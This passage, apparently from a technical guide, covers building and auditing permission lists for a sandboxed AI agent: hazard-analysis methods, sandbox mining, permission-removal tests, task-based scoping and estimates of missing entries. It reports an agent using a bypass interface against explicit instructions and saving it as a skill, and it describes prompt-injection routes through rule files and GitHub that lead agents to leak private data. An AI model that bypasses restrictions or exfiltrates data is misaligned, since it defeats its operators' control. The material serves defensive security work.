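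FMEA is poor at finding hazards that arise when no component fails. For example, if the logging service is missing from the permission list, the agent's actions go unrecorded even though the firewall, the logging service and the agent all work as designed.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) for this kind of problem. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people, teams or programs give commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback comes back. Third, they identify unsafe control actions, which are the ways each command could cause a hazard. The controller might fail to give the command, give it when it is unsafe,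 give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe control action might happen.

The STPA row for one of the operator's commands might look like this:

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator halts the agent | Logging stops and the agent keeps working unrecorded | The agent stops halfway through moving a database and leaves it unusable | The halt comes after the agent has already reached an unapproved host | The operator lifts the halt before logging has resumed |

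In the first case, an operator might fail to halt the agent because an idle agent also produces no log entries, so the silence looks normal. A regular test message from the sandbox to the logging service would let the operator tell an idle agent from a broken logging connection. An FMEA might not have led to this fix, because the operator's mistaken belief is not a component with a failure mode.

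A finished STPA table covers all four ways that each command in the control structure can be unsafe, but it omits any command or controller that the analysts left out of that structure.

### STPA on an AI agent

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from a 2025 safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) In the scenario, an AI company uses a language-model agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a team of developers can shut the agent down.

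He worked through a small part of this. He listed six possible losses and started from a threat model with 18 hazards, then followed one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside. He explained in detail four of the unsafe control actions he found. In one, the developers delay a shutdown because competitive pressure overrides the security rules. In another, a bug stops the agent's memory from resetting, and nobody checks whether the reset worked. The other two involve an auditor who wrongly approves the agent's work, and an agent that keeps information past a reset in storage it is allowed to use.

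The delayed shutdown is the strongest example in favour of STPA because it comes from a conflict between a company's commercial goals and its security rules, and an analyst looking only at software would be unlikely to list it. But the study is a demonstration and doesn't compare STPA with other methods. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding factors it left out was not a hard test. Mylius acknowledges this and adds that other systematic methods might produce similar results. His practical evidence for STPA comes from a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is a good reason to try STPA, but it doesn't show what the two engineers missed.

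Critics may object that STPA is subjective because it relies on expert judgement and produces no numbers. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the most appropriate method for frontier AI, since data are sparse and the potential harms severe, and that quantitative methods can fail for events with no precedent. This is a reasonable defence of doing without probabilities. But "subjective" can also mean that two competent analysts would produce different lists for the same system, which is no less of a problem when data are sparse. Researchers can measure how much the lists differ by giving several analysts the same system, as some have done with older methods.

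### How much analysts find

*Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, summarises the results of industrial case studies in which Suokas compared hazard analysis methods. He measured each method's coverage and validity. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards in the experiment that it was designed to look for (coverage) and 71% of the hazards in accident reports (validity).

Coverage is close to a measure of internal completeness, because hazards outside the method's search pattern don't lower it. Validity compares the method's results with accident reports, and by that measure HAZOP missed 29% of the hazards. The true share may be higher, since accident reports contain only hazards that have already caused accidents.

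Suokas also found that the results depended on who did the work. He compared what one analyst or team found with everything found in the experiment. The share reached 100% for hazards in only one of three HAZOP studies, and fell as low as 50% when he also counted the deviations and underlying conditions that lead to accidents. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. These results are for HAZOP, but STPA analysts also have to choose what to draw and judge what is unsafe, so they probably wouldn't agree much better.

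Caseley and colleagues had an unusually good opportunity to test this. Two contractors were competing for the same UK Ministry of Defence contract, for equipment fitted to a land vehicle. They had the same user requirements and followed the same safety standard. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and they spent almost the same number of hours on the related safety tasks. An independent auditor compared their hazard logs halfway through the assessment phase, and a different auditor did so at the end:

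| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both logs | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in total | 56 | 46 |

The halfway figures leave out hazards from optional features that the customer later dropped. By the end, each contractor had missed five or six hazards that the other had found. If the two teams worked independently, an estimate based on the overlap puts each log at 85 to 87.5% of all the hazards. The missed hazards were ordinary ones. For example, one contractor missed excessive vibration and the other missed inadequate ventilation.

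The improvement between the two comparisons is harder to interpret. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the process had matured, but the total number of different hazards fell by ten, so the contractors must have done more than add hazards they had missed. They may have merged or dropped entries as their designs changed. The second auditor may also have been more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard, which took judgement. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications.

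The contractors sometimes disagreed about the severity of a hazard they had both listed. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards and differed by one grade on seven. On two others, one contractor put "negligible" where the other put "catastrophic". Differences between the designs explained most of these gaps. One contractor used more toxic materials, for instance. Even so, finding the same hazard in a competitor's log gives only limited reassurance.

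Caseley and colleagues count the shared standard, similar methods and similar staff among the reasons for confidence in their results. These similarities make the comparison fair, but they also make it more likely that both teams overlooked the same hazards, which would appear in neither log.

Jackson and then Sanders found gaps in Leveson's textbook example, which suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem either. Ladkin didn't say in the 2016 mailing-list discussion what the missing features were, so the story doesn't show that these gaps were dangerous.

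### What a full table proves

An AI tool illustrates the difference between a full table and a complete list. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a program that uses language models to carry out STPA. They then had it analyse a description of itself, a method they called meta-STPA, to find out what could go wrong with such tools.

The tool guarantees a full table. The model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary code then creates four slots for every command, and the model must fill each with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool, it filled all 156 slots, and every entry had a link to a hazard and a constraint meant to prevent it. Tetteh and colleagues say that the tool's design guarantees these results.

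With four slots per command, 156 slots correspond to 39 commands. But a model wrote the list of commands, and other models wrote very different lists for the same tool. GPT-4o produced 48 entries, which would be 12 commands. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 224 in one run and 248 in another, or 56 and 62 commands. All of these tables were full by design, so an assessor who checks only for empty cells would pass all of them. The longer tables may split a single command into several, so 62 commands are not necessarily better than 39.

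In a separate test, the researchers had models from five vendors analyse the same three hardware systems: an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. The average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five were older models, and newer ones might differ less. No safety engineers scored the results, so nobody knows how many of the extra entries were real hazards or how many hazards even the longest list missed.

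The wording of the input also affected how many entries the models produced. They produced 60 from a 66-word description of the tool and 80 from a 490-word description that listed the same components. Matching entries was again difficult. When the researchers compared different models' unsafe control actions, 22% matched by shared words and 75% by meaning.

A full table can therefore go wrong in several ways. It may lack rows because nobody listed a part. The questions may be too narrow to bring out a hazard, as Pumfrey conceded about guide words. The answers can also be wrong or empty. In the hardware test, one model returned eight answers that the program couldn't read, and the program recorded them as "not applicable" so that the run could finish. An auditor can find the unreadable answers in the program's records, but their cells count as filled in the table.

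Even if every answer is right, the table proves at most internal completeness, because every cell refers to something in the model. Suppose two sandboxes have identical diagrams, but one has a shared disk that nobody drew. Both HAZOPs have 84 cells, and both teams can fill them all correctly and produce identical tables. An assessor would have to inspect the machines to find out which sandbox has the disk.

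### Choosing and combining methods

The choice of method should depend mostly on where the danger is likely to come from and on which lists of parts the analysts can trust:

| Method | Best suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP or SHARD | Plants and software with a reliable diagram of flows | Flows that are not on the diagram |
| FMEA | Hardware whose failure modes are well known | Harm that occurs while every component works |
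| STPA | Systems that people and programs control together | Controllers and commands that nobody drew |
| Ontological analysis | Small designs that justify the cost of formal work | Anything the vocabulary has no word for |
| Shared resource matrix | Programs that must stay isolated from each other | Unlisted resources, and harm done through a permitted route |

For the sandbox, the shared resource matrix is probably the best place to start, because the operator's main worry is a route that nobody intended. STPA would come next, since much of the protection depends on people noticing things and giving commands. A HAZOP of the flows between the agent and the approved services would take little work, because there are only three services, and it would catch the upload permission. FMEA would probably add the least.

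Analysts need to limit the work on larger systems. Pumfrey and a colleague spent about 300 hours on the nine main data flows of a car's braking system, partly because they kept changing the design and having to repeat the analysis. For a while, their analysis matched no version of the design. Pumfrey concluded that each analysis must apply to one frozen version. He also recommends starting with the system's outputs and working backwards. If no deviation of an output is hazardous, the flows that feed only that output need little attention. A full team is worthwhile for the overall design, but he found one or two analysts enough for the details.

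ASEMS tells projects to combine several methods, but how much a second method helps depends on whether it misses the same hazards as the first. Suppose a system has 100 hazards and each of two methods finds 85. If their misses are unrelated, the second method will find about 13 of the 15 hazards that the first missed, leaving about two. If instead both teams work from the same diagram, and ten of the hazards involve parts that are not on it, neither method can find those ten. The second method then reduces the number missed only from 15 to about ten.

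If a HAZOP and an STPA of the sandbox both took their parts from the operator's diagram, both would miss the shared disk, even though they would appear in a hazard log as two different methods. Changing the source of the parts list would help more than asking different questions about the same parts. The team could fill the rows of a shared resource matrix from the machine's own record of attached storage, network connections and user accounts, which would include the disk even if nobody remembered it. Bringing in people who did not design the system also helps. In Pumfrey's trials, engineers who knew a finished system well found it hard to take a fresh look at it and were reluctant to spend time on areas they thought they had already documented.

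## Building a permission list from observed use

An operator can also build a permission list by watching a program work and permitting what it does. This doesn't require a diagram or a team of analysts, which is probably why so many lists begin this way. The resulting list should follow the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should hold only the permissions it needs for its job. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in a 1975 paper, along with fail-safe defaults, the principle behind default deny.

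Neither principle helps unless the system checks every access when it happens, which security engineers call complete mediation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that AI agents need this check at every tool call, because a broad credential issued at the start of a task does little to establish whether a particular action is allowed.

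Real permission lists tend to be far too long. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. But a program may still need a permission it hasn't used, such as permission to restore a backup, which it may not have to do for years.

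### From a recording to a rule

The usual procedure starts with a recording mode, in which the system allows every access and logs it. The operator turns the log into rules and switches the system to enforcement, so that it blocks anything the rules don't cover. When it blocks legitimate work, someone adds a rule.

Most of the judgement goes into turning the log into rules. Suppose the sandbox operator records the agent for two weeks, during which it downloads 40 libraries from the package server. A list of exactly those 40 would block the next new library, so the operator permits downloads of anything on the server. If the server holds 100,000 libraries, the rule permits 99,960 that nobody has observed the agent downloading. If the rule covers the whole server without specifying the direction of transfer, it also permits uploads. The log contains no uploads, and the operator could not have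 worked out from it how broad to make the rule.

The recording also covers only the work that came up during those two weeks. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (Wan, Lo and colleagues, 2017) describes a program's observed behaviour as a lower bound on what it can do. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives an upper bound, because it usually includes behaviour that never occurs in practice. A list of what the program needs should lie between these bounds. The upper bound is not much use for an AI agent, because a language model chooses the actions and the surrounding code may allow almost any of them.

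### How quickly a mined list levels off

Sandbox mining replaces the weeks of waiting with automatic tests. Konrad Jamrozik, Philipp von Styp-Rekowsky and Andreas Zeller published the idea in 2016, and *Mining Sandboxes* (Jamrozik, 2018) describes their experiments on Android phones in full. A test generator presses an app's buttons while a monitor records every sensitive request the app makes to the operating system, such as a request for the user's location. Afterwards, if the app makes a sensitive request that did not occur during testing, a sandbox interrupts the app and asks the user whether to allow the request. A hidden malicious function therefore either shows up during testing or may be blocked later.

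Jamrozik tested 13 popular apps, running the generator for two hours on each of 12 and for three and a half hours on Snapchat. Ten of the 12 lists stopped growing within the first hour and the other two within two hours. Snapchat's list levelled off in under ten minutes. He then wrote 18 scripts of common uses, such as opening a document or sending a photo, and ran them in the sandboxes. The sandboxes interrupted the scripts only twice.

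Wan and colleagues applied the method to containers, which are groups of programs that share a computer's operating system but run in isolation from other groups. They ran standard performance tests on eight of the most popular containers for Docker, a widely used container system, and listed the system calls each container made. System calls are requests to the core of the operating system to do things like open a file. All eight lists stopped growing within two minutes. They had between 66 and 105 entries, whereas Docker's default list allows more than 300 system calls. With these lists enforced, none of 30 scripted use cases had a system call refused.

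| What the list contains | Programs tested | When the list levelled off | Refusals in later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests by Android apps | 13 | Within two hours for every app | 2 in 18 use cases |
| The same requests, each tied to the button that triggers it | 13 | Five lists still growing after two hours | 8 in 18 use cases |
| System calls by containers | 8 | Within two minutes for every container | 0 in 30 use cases |

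These are good results for a method that takes so little effort, but the zero is less impressive than it looks. Nine of the 30 use cases are commands to the Redis database, and the performance test that Wan and colleagues used to build the Redis list runs all nine. Most of the web server use cases fetch a page, as the tests had done. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the containers keep working when they repeat what they did during mining. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their use cases don't cover everything the containers can do.

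The two interruptions on Android are more informative. One came in the eBay app, where the use case needed a login that the generator didn't have, so it had never reached the part of the app behind the login screen. The other came when a photo editor opened an existing picture on a memory card, which the generator had not done. Both apps' lists had already levelled off because the generator had run out of new actions it could perform, so more hours of the same testing would probably not have helped.

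Jamrozik acknowledges that a flat curve can reflect the limits of either the app or the generator. In a second study, he ran the generator for three minutes on the most popular app in each of 26 categories and found clear examples of the generator's limits. In one app, the "OK" button on a pop-up was not marked as clickable, so the generator kept pressing three items hidden behind the pop-up. In another, it treated a slow loading screen as an app with nothing to explore and stopped.

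The middle row of the table shows results for a more precise rule, in which the list records which button leads to each request. An app that may read the user's phone number on the registration screen then can't read it anywhere else without asking. This leaves an attacker fewer opportunities, but it produced four times as many interruptions. Jamrozik blames some of the continued growth on his monitor, which kept linking background requests to whatever button the generator had pressed last.

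A list also goes out of date when the program changes. Jamrozik compared two versions of Snapchat and found that the newer one used only two more kinds of sensitive request than the older one. But seven of its kinds were new, so five old ones had disappeared. An operator who compared only the lengths of the lists would have missed most of the change.

### When the recording contains something it shouldn't

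Recording also assumes that the program behaves well while it is being observed. Wan and colleagues warn that if a container is malicious from the start, its malicious system calls go onto the list along with the rest. Jamrozik makes the same point about apps, and both conclude that without a specification of what the program is supposed to do, a mined list cannot separate harmless from harmful behaviour.

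A mined list can contain surplus entries even when nobody has acted maliciously. Wan and colleagues mined a list of 24 system calls for a container that only prints a message. Docker's own start-up code makes 22 of those calls before the program begins. They have to stay on the list because the restrictions take effect before the start-up code has finished, so the program keeps permissions it doesn't need.

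Wan and colleagues' rules also ignore a system call's arguments, such as which file to write to. A program that wrote to one file during testing is therefore allowed to write to any file that other protections leave open. The researchers note that some attacks use the same memory-management calls as ordinary programs, so a list of call names can't block them. They hoped to add arguments to the rules later, but expected this to block legitimate work more often.

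An AI agent may find a way around a restriction while its use is being recorded. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a reported incident with an open-source agent system that saves useful skills for later tasks. The agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The system then saved the bypass as a reusable skill and kept improving it. Nobody had reviewed what the system saved, so the process relied on the false assumption that the operator would permit any method that had worked.

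An operator who builds a list from a recording therefore needs to review it against another source, most obviously the hazard log. If the log records that other teams could install an altered library, the operator can strike out any permission to upload libraries, even if the agent used it often.

### Removing one permission at a time

Reviewing a long list by hand is slow, but some of the work can be automated. A tester takes away one permission and checks whether the agent can still finish its task, rather than recording what the agent uses.

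*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for coding agents. These agents read rule files, text files that explain a project's conventions and how to test it. An attacker can plant instructions in such a file, for example to upload private data before starting work. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The tool looks for rule files whose instructions require more access than the task needs.

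Their worked example is a request to rename a function in a shopping-cart program. The project's rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine first. The test then runs as follows:

1. A language model translates the instruction into separate permissions. Here there are three: read the archive, run the transfer program, and connect to the outside machine.
2. The tool builds a sandbox with all three permissions, plus the baseline access that the renaming requires.
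3. It builds three more sandboxes, each lacking one of the permissions, and checks that the access has really gone. If another entry still allows the same connection, the removal proves nothing.
4. The agent attempts the same task in all four sandboxes, starting each time from the same files and with the same rule file in front of it.
5. The tool checks the finished program with tests written independently of the rule file. If the program passes both with and without a permission, the permission was unnecessary for that task.

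It is important that the tests are independent of the rule file. If the file could define success, an attacker could write that success includes the upload, and the upload would then count as necessary.

Shi and colleagues ran the tool on 314 rule files containing attacks and 85 benign ones. It flagged every file containing an attack and wrongly flagged three of the benign files (3.5%). Each file took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 to test.

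The perfect score partly reflects the kind of attack, because the removal test is designed to find instructions to do something unrelated to the task. The test would miss an attack that misuses a permission the task needs, because removing that permission would make the task fail. The false alarms could also be a nuisance in practice. If one rule file in a thousand is malicious and the error rates stay the same, the tool will flag about 35 benign files for every attack.

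The test can mislead an operator who uses it to shorten a permission list. Suppose the sandbox can reach two package servers that hold the same libraries. With either one removed, the agent uses the other and finishes its task, so the test marks both as unnecessary. If the operator deletes both, the agent can't finish. The check in step 3 would not catch this, since the removed server is unreachable. The operator can avoid the problem by deleting one entry, repeating the test on the shorter list, and stopping when no single entry can be removed. A list of 20 permissions then needs 21 runs for each task, one with everything allowed and one for each attempted removal, which is affordable at these prices.

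The removal test leaves only permissions needed for the tasks that the operator tried. If none of those tasks involved restoring a backup, the test will remove the permission to restore one. Like the recording, the test therefore depends on how well the chosen tasks match the demand profile. It also can't find a missing permission, since it only removes entries.

### Predicting a list from the task description

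A permission list depends less on past use if the agent gets a new one for every task. Human employees usually get permissions for a whole role, because deciding them for each piece of work would take too long. An AI agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict which permissions the task will need.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each description came with a label giving the minimum set of permissions it required, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of them, and gave a larger general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, six examples and a description of the permissions. Both then had to predict the permissions for the remaining 100 tasks:

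| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks denied at least one permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks granted at least one permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |

Both models denied some needed permissions and granted some unneeded ones. Each prediction comes with a confidence value, so an operator can raise or lower the confidence required to grant a permission. But this mostly trades one error for the other, and a small reduction in one can bring a large increase in the other. Haiku's most permissive setting cut the share of tasks denied a needed permission from 11% to 10%, but raised the average risk from unneeded permissions, weighted by how dangerous each one was, from 1.12 to 2.88.

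Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that are correct) should be at least 0.90. Neither model met it at any of the six settings tried. Both models are weak for late 2026, and a stronger one might do better, but a clearer task description might help just as much.

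The case for task-based lists rests on a different figure, the share of risk-weighted permissions removed. Compared with granting every permission to everyone, limits based on department removed 27.9%, and adding the task classifier raised this to 84.4%. This large gain is probably real, since most tasks need only a few of their department's permissions. However, the measure also gives credit for removing permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The labels also came from the invented company's written policy, so the evaluation doesn't measure how many real tasks would turn out, partway through, to need something their descriptions didn't mention.

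Zabolotnii summarises another study, in which more capable models had to infer the permissions for a task. They too left out permissions the work required and granted unused or sensitive ones. According to that summary, the study concluded that the problem is not that models are too cautious or too permissive, which fits Noyan's figures. If a model misunderstands what a task involves, no confidence threshold will correct both its omissions and its extra grants.

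### Lists that grow by approval

Many operators rely on users to fill gaps in the list. When the agent needs something that isn't listed, it asks the user, whose answer may become a new entry. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The main alternative was automatic review by another AI model, which saved users effort but gave them little idea of what it would allow. Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, none of which fully combined low effort for users, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

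Users who see a lot of prompts tend to approve too much, according to earlier research that Michael and Roesner cite. Parkinson and colleagues report that an unnamed vendor said users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. A researcher can't tell from that rate alone whether users clicked "yes" without looking, and would also have to know which requests were bad. If 5% of the requests were bad, users could have refused all of those and still approved 93% overall, or they could have approved all of those and refused only harmless ones.

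*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

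People who wrote rules beforehand blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), and about 15 points less than the AI reviewer. The rule-writers saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included.

The main reason seems to be that they hardly used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent tried to act. At four rules each, the 140 rules came from 35 people, who faced 245 excessive actions in total. Of these, 148 (about 60%) went ahead, 133 after the user approved them and only 15 automatically under an "allow" rule.

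Yan counts an action as overreach if it falls outside the original request. Some participants may have liked what the agent proposed, which is reasonable. The day was also simulated, so nobody could lose real money or email. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show exactly why the rule-writers did worse. But it does undermine the idea that a list is trustworthy because the user wrote or approved every entry.

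Approvals also add entries to a list but never remove them. To counter this, Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions instead of giving them. The agent starts with a small baseline and borrows anything else from a budget for a limited time, after which the loan lapses automatically. If the agent keeps needing the same permission for legitimate work, the owner considers adding it to the baseline. They have not yet tested the scheme. Its weak point may be that the owner has to tell legitimate need from repeated requests for something unnecessary, since both create a record of persistent demand.

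### Permissions that combine

Even when every entry in a list is justified, the entries together can allow something that nobody would have approved. Judging entries one at a time, as we have so far, can miss this. Parkinson and colleagues describe an agent that can read private data, read text from untrusted sources and send messages outside. Each ability is necessary for many jobs, but an agent with all three can read a planted instruction, follow it, and send the private data to a stranger. They cite a report of this happening through GitHub, where an instruction in a public project led an agent to publish data from its user's private projects. Checking each permission separately would have found nothing unusual, because people routinely let agents read and write on GitHub.

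Even a list of 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, which nobody will review by hand. The practical approach is to label each permission with the properties that matter and forbid certain combinations of properties. Parkinson and colleagues would apply such a rule to everything the agent has held since its session began. Otherwise, an agent could read private data, give up that access, and then acquire a permission that the rule forbids alongside it, while still retaining what it had read.

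Such prohibitions can block legitimate tasks. Noyan derived a set of forbidden combinations from the invented company's policy and tested their effect if the task classifier failed completely. In three departments, they removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions but also blocked between 6% and 31% of the legitimate tasks. When the classifier worked, they added no measurable benefit. Noyan attributes these results to the 15 permissions being too coarse, and argues that the system should check combinations while the agent works, when it can detect which ones are in use.

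Permissions can also combine across agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve another agent's access to it. Or one agent may write to a file that another reads and acts on. Parisel's method draws an arrow from one agent to another when the first could influence the second in ways like these and the possible damage exceeds a chosen threshold. The analyst then examines everything an agent could reach by following the arrows. The method deliberately includes many paths that will never carry an attack. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on accumulated permissions among the main gaps in current systems for controlling agents.

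Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no general procedure can take any set of permissions and work out everything they could lead to. They described a protection system as a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each resource. Each cell holds the rights that the program or user has over the resource. A fixed set of commands can change the table, for example "if program A owns a file, A may give program B the right to read it". Commands can also create new programs and files, which adds rows and columns. The procedure would have to determine whether any sequence of commands could leak a certain right, meaning put it into a cell that doesn't already have it.

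Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The contents of the cells represent the machine's memory, each command carries out one step of its program, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches a chosen final state. Alan Turing had shown that no procedure can decide for every such machine whether it will stop. A procedure that could decide for every protection system whether a right can leak would also solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists.

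The result rules out any single procedure that works for every protection system, but leaves open whether an analyst can settle the question for a particular one. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that the question is decidable if each command makes only a single elementary change to the table. It is decidable too if commands can't create new programs or resources, because the table then has a finite number of possible states and a computer can in principle search them all. Parisel draws the practical lesson that the problem is generally hard unless the designer restricts the system.

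Suppose the sandbox has four programs (the agent and the three services), five resources and two rights (read and write). This gives 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 possible permissions and 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible tables. The search is much easier if commands can only add permissions and never depend on one being absent. The operator can then start with the current table, apply every possible command, and repeat until nothing changes. At most 40 permissions can be added, so the process soon ends, and the final table contains every permission the agent could ever obtain under those commands.

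A coding agent keeps creating new files, which breaks the assumption of a fixed table. The operator can restore it by treating all the files the agent creates as a single resource. The calculation may then report leaks that can't happen, but it won't miss any that the commands allow. It will still miss a route through a service whose permissions are not in the table, so the operator also has to include what each service can reach.

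## Estimating how many entries are still missing

The sandbox operator can't calculate what an unlisted service would allow, but a rough estimate of how many services are missing would help. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a partly surveyed forest, and software engineers have borrowed several of their methods. These methods all extrapolate from what people have already found, so they work best when the missing entries resemble the rare ones on the list.

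### Two teams and their overlap

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, tag them, let them go, and later make a second catch. If half the animals in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population. In hazard analysis, one team's list serves as the first catch and another team's list serves as the second.

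Suppose team A finds 20 hazards in the sandbox and team B, working independently, finds 15. Ten hazards are on both lists, so team A found two-thirds of team B's hazards. If B's hazards are a fair sample, A found about two-thirds of all the hazards there are, and the total is about 30. In general,

estimated total = (A's hazards × B's hazards) ÷ hazards on both lists

The teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, so about five are missing. This estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the lists shared 12 hazards instead of 10, the estimated total would be 25, with two missing, and if they shared eight, it would be 37.5, with about ten missing.

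Now suppose the system has 20 more hazards that neither team could have found, because they all involve the shared disk and both teams worked from a diagram without it. Team A still finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, so the estimate is still 30. But the true total is 50, and 25 hazards are missing. No calculation from these three numbers can correct the estimate, because the 20 extra hazards don't affect any of them.

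Hazards that are hard to find can make the estimate too low, even if they aren't impossible to find. Suppose there are 20 easy hazards, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 18 easy hazards and two hard ones, and about 16.4 hazards are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4, or about 24.4. The teams have found 23.6 different hazards between them, so the estimate implies that less than one is missing, when more than 16 are.

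The two defence contractors' final hazard logs look much like this. Their overlap gives an estimated total of 46.9 hazards, and the contractors already knew of 46. Caseley and colleagues found this encouraging but warned that easy-to-find hazards can bias the method. We can't tell from the overlap alone whether the logs were nearly complete or held mostly the easy hazards.

Differences between the two designs can instead raise the estimate, because a hazard that exists in only one design can't appear in both logs and so lowers the overlap. This may partly explain why the halfway logs gave a much higher estimate, 67.5.

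### How many inspectors

Software engineers tried capture-recapture on design defects before anyone applied it to these hazard logs. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, Eick and colleagues proposed using it to predict how many defects remain after several people have inspected a design, which would help a project decide whether to inspect it again. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) set out to evaluate the idea in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, and noted that few earlier studies had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number.

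They recommended a model in which some defects are easier to find than others, and an estimator called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife multiplies the number of defects that only one of the k inspectors found by (k − 1)/k and adds the result to the number of known defects. If many defects were found by only one inspector each, the inspectors probably all missed some others.

This needs a fair number of inspectors. Applied to the 20 easy and 20 hard hazards, with each inspector as good as one of the teams, the jackknife gives these average results:

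| Inspectors | Different hazards found | Found by exactly one inspector | Jackknife estimate (true total 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.6 | 7.2 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 5.9 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 33.0 | 7.7 | 40.0 |

With two inspectors, the jackknife is little better than the basic formula. With ten, its estimate is very good, although the exact match is partly luck (twenty would give about 43). The number of inspectors needed depends on how difficult the hard hazards are to find, so it won't always be ten. If each inspector had a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding each hard hazard, ten inspectors would still miss most of them.

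Briand and colleagues tried using the prediction errors from past inspections to correct the next prediction, but found that this method had theoretical limitations, which their data confirmed. In any case, few hazard logs come from even two independent teams, so an estimate from a single team's records would be more widely useful.

### Entries seen only once

Suppose the operator examines 200 of the agent's requests and sorts them into 25 kinds by what the agent was trying to reach. Six kinds occur only once and three exactly twice. The operator wants to know the missing mass, which is the probability that the next request will be of a kind not yet on the list.

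The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next request will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, here 6 ÷ 200 = 3%. If the order of the requests doesn't matter, any of the 200 was equally likely to arrive last. The last request would have been new only if none of the other 199 was of the same kind, which is true of the six requests whose kinds occur once. The last request therefore had a 6 in 200 chance of being new, and the next one should have about the same chance.

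The same argument works in symbols. Let pᵢ be the probability that a request is of kind i. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n requests is the sum over all kinds of

n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the probability that the first n − 1 requests miss kind i and the next one hits it, so the sum equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 requests. This holds however many kinds there are and whether or not they are equally common, so the mixture of easy and hard hazards that invalidated the two-team estimate does not invalidate this one.

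At 3%, the operator can expect the next new kind after about 33 requests. But the 3% is based on only six kinds seen once. Another 200 requests from the same work could easily contain three such kinds, or ten, which would put the estimate anywhere from 1.5% to 5%.

I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953. He credited Alan Turing with developing it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War (Böhme 2018, *STADS*).

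### From a probability to a count

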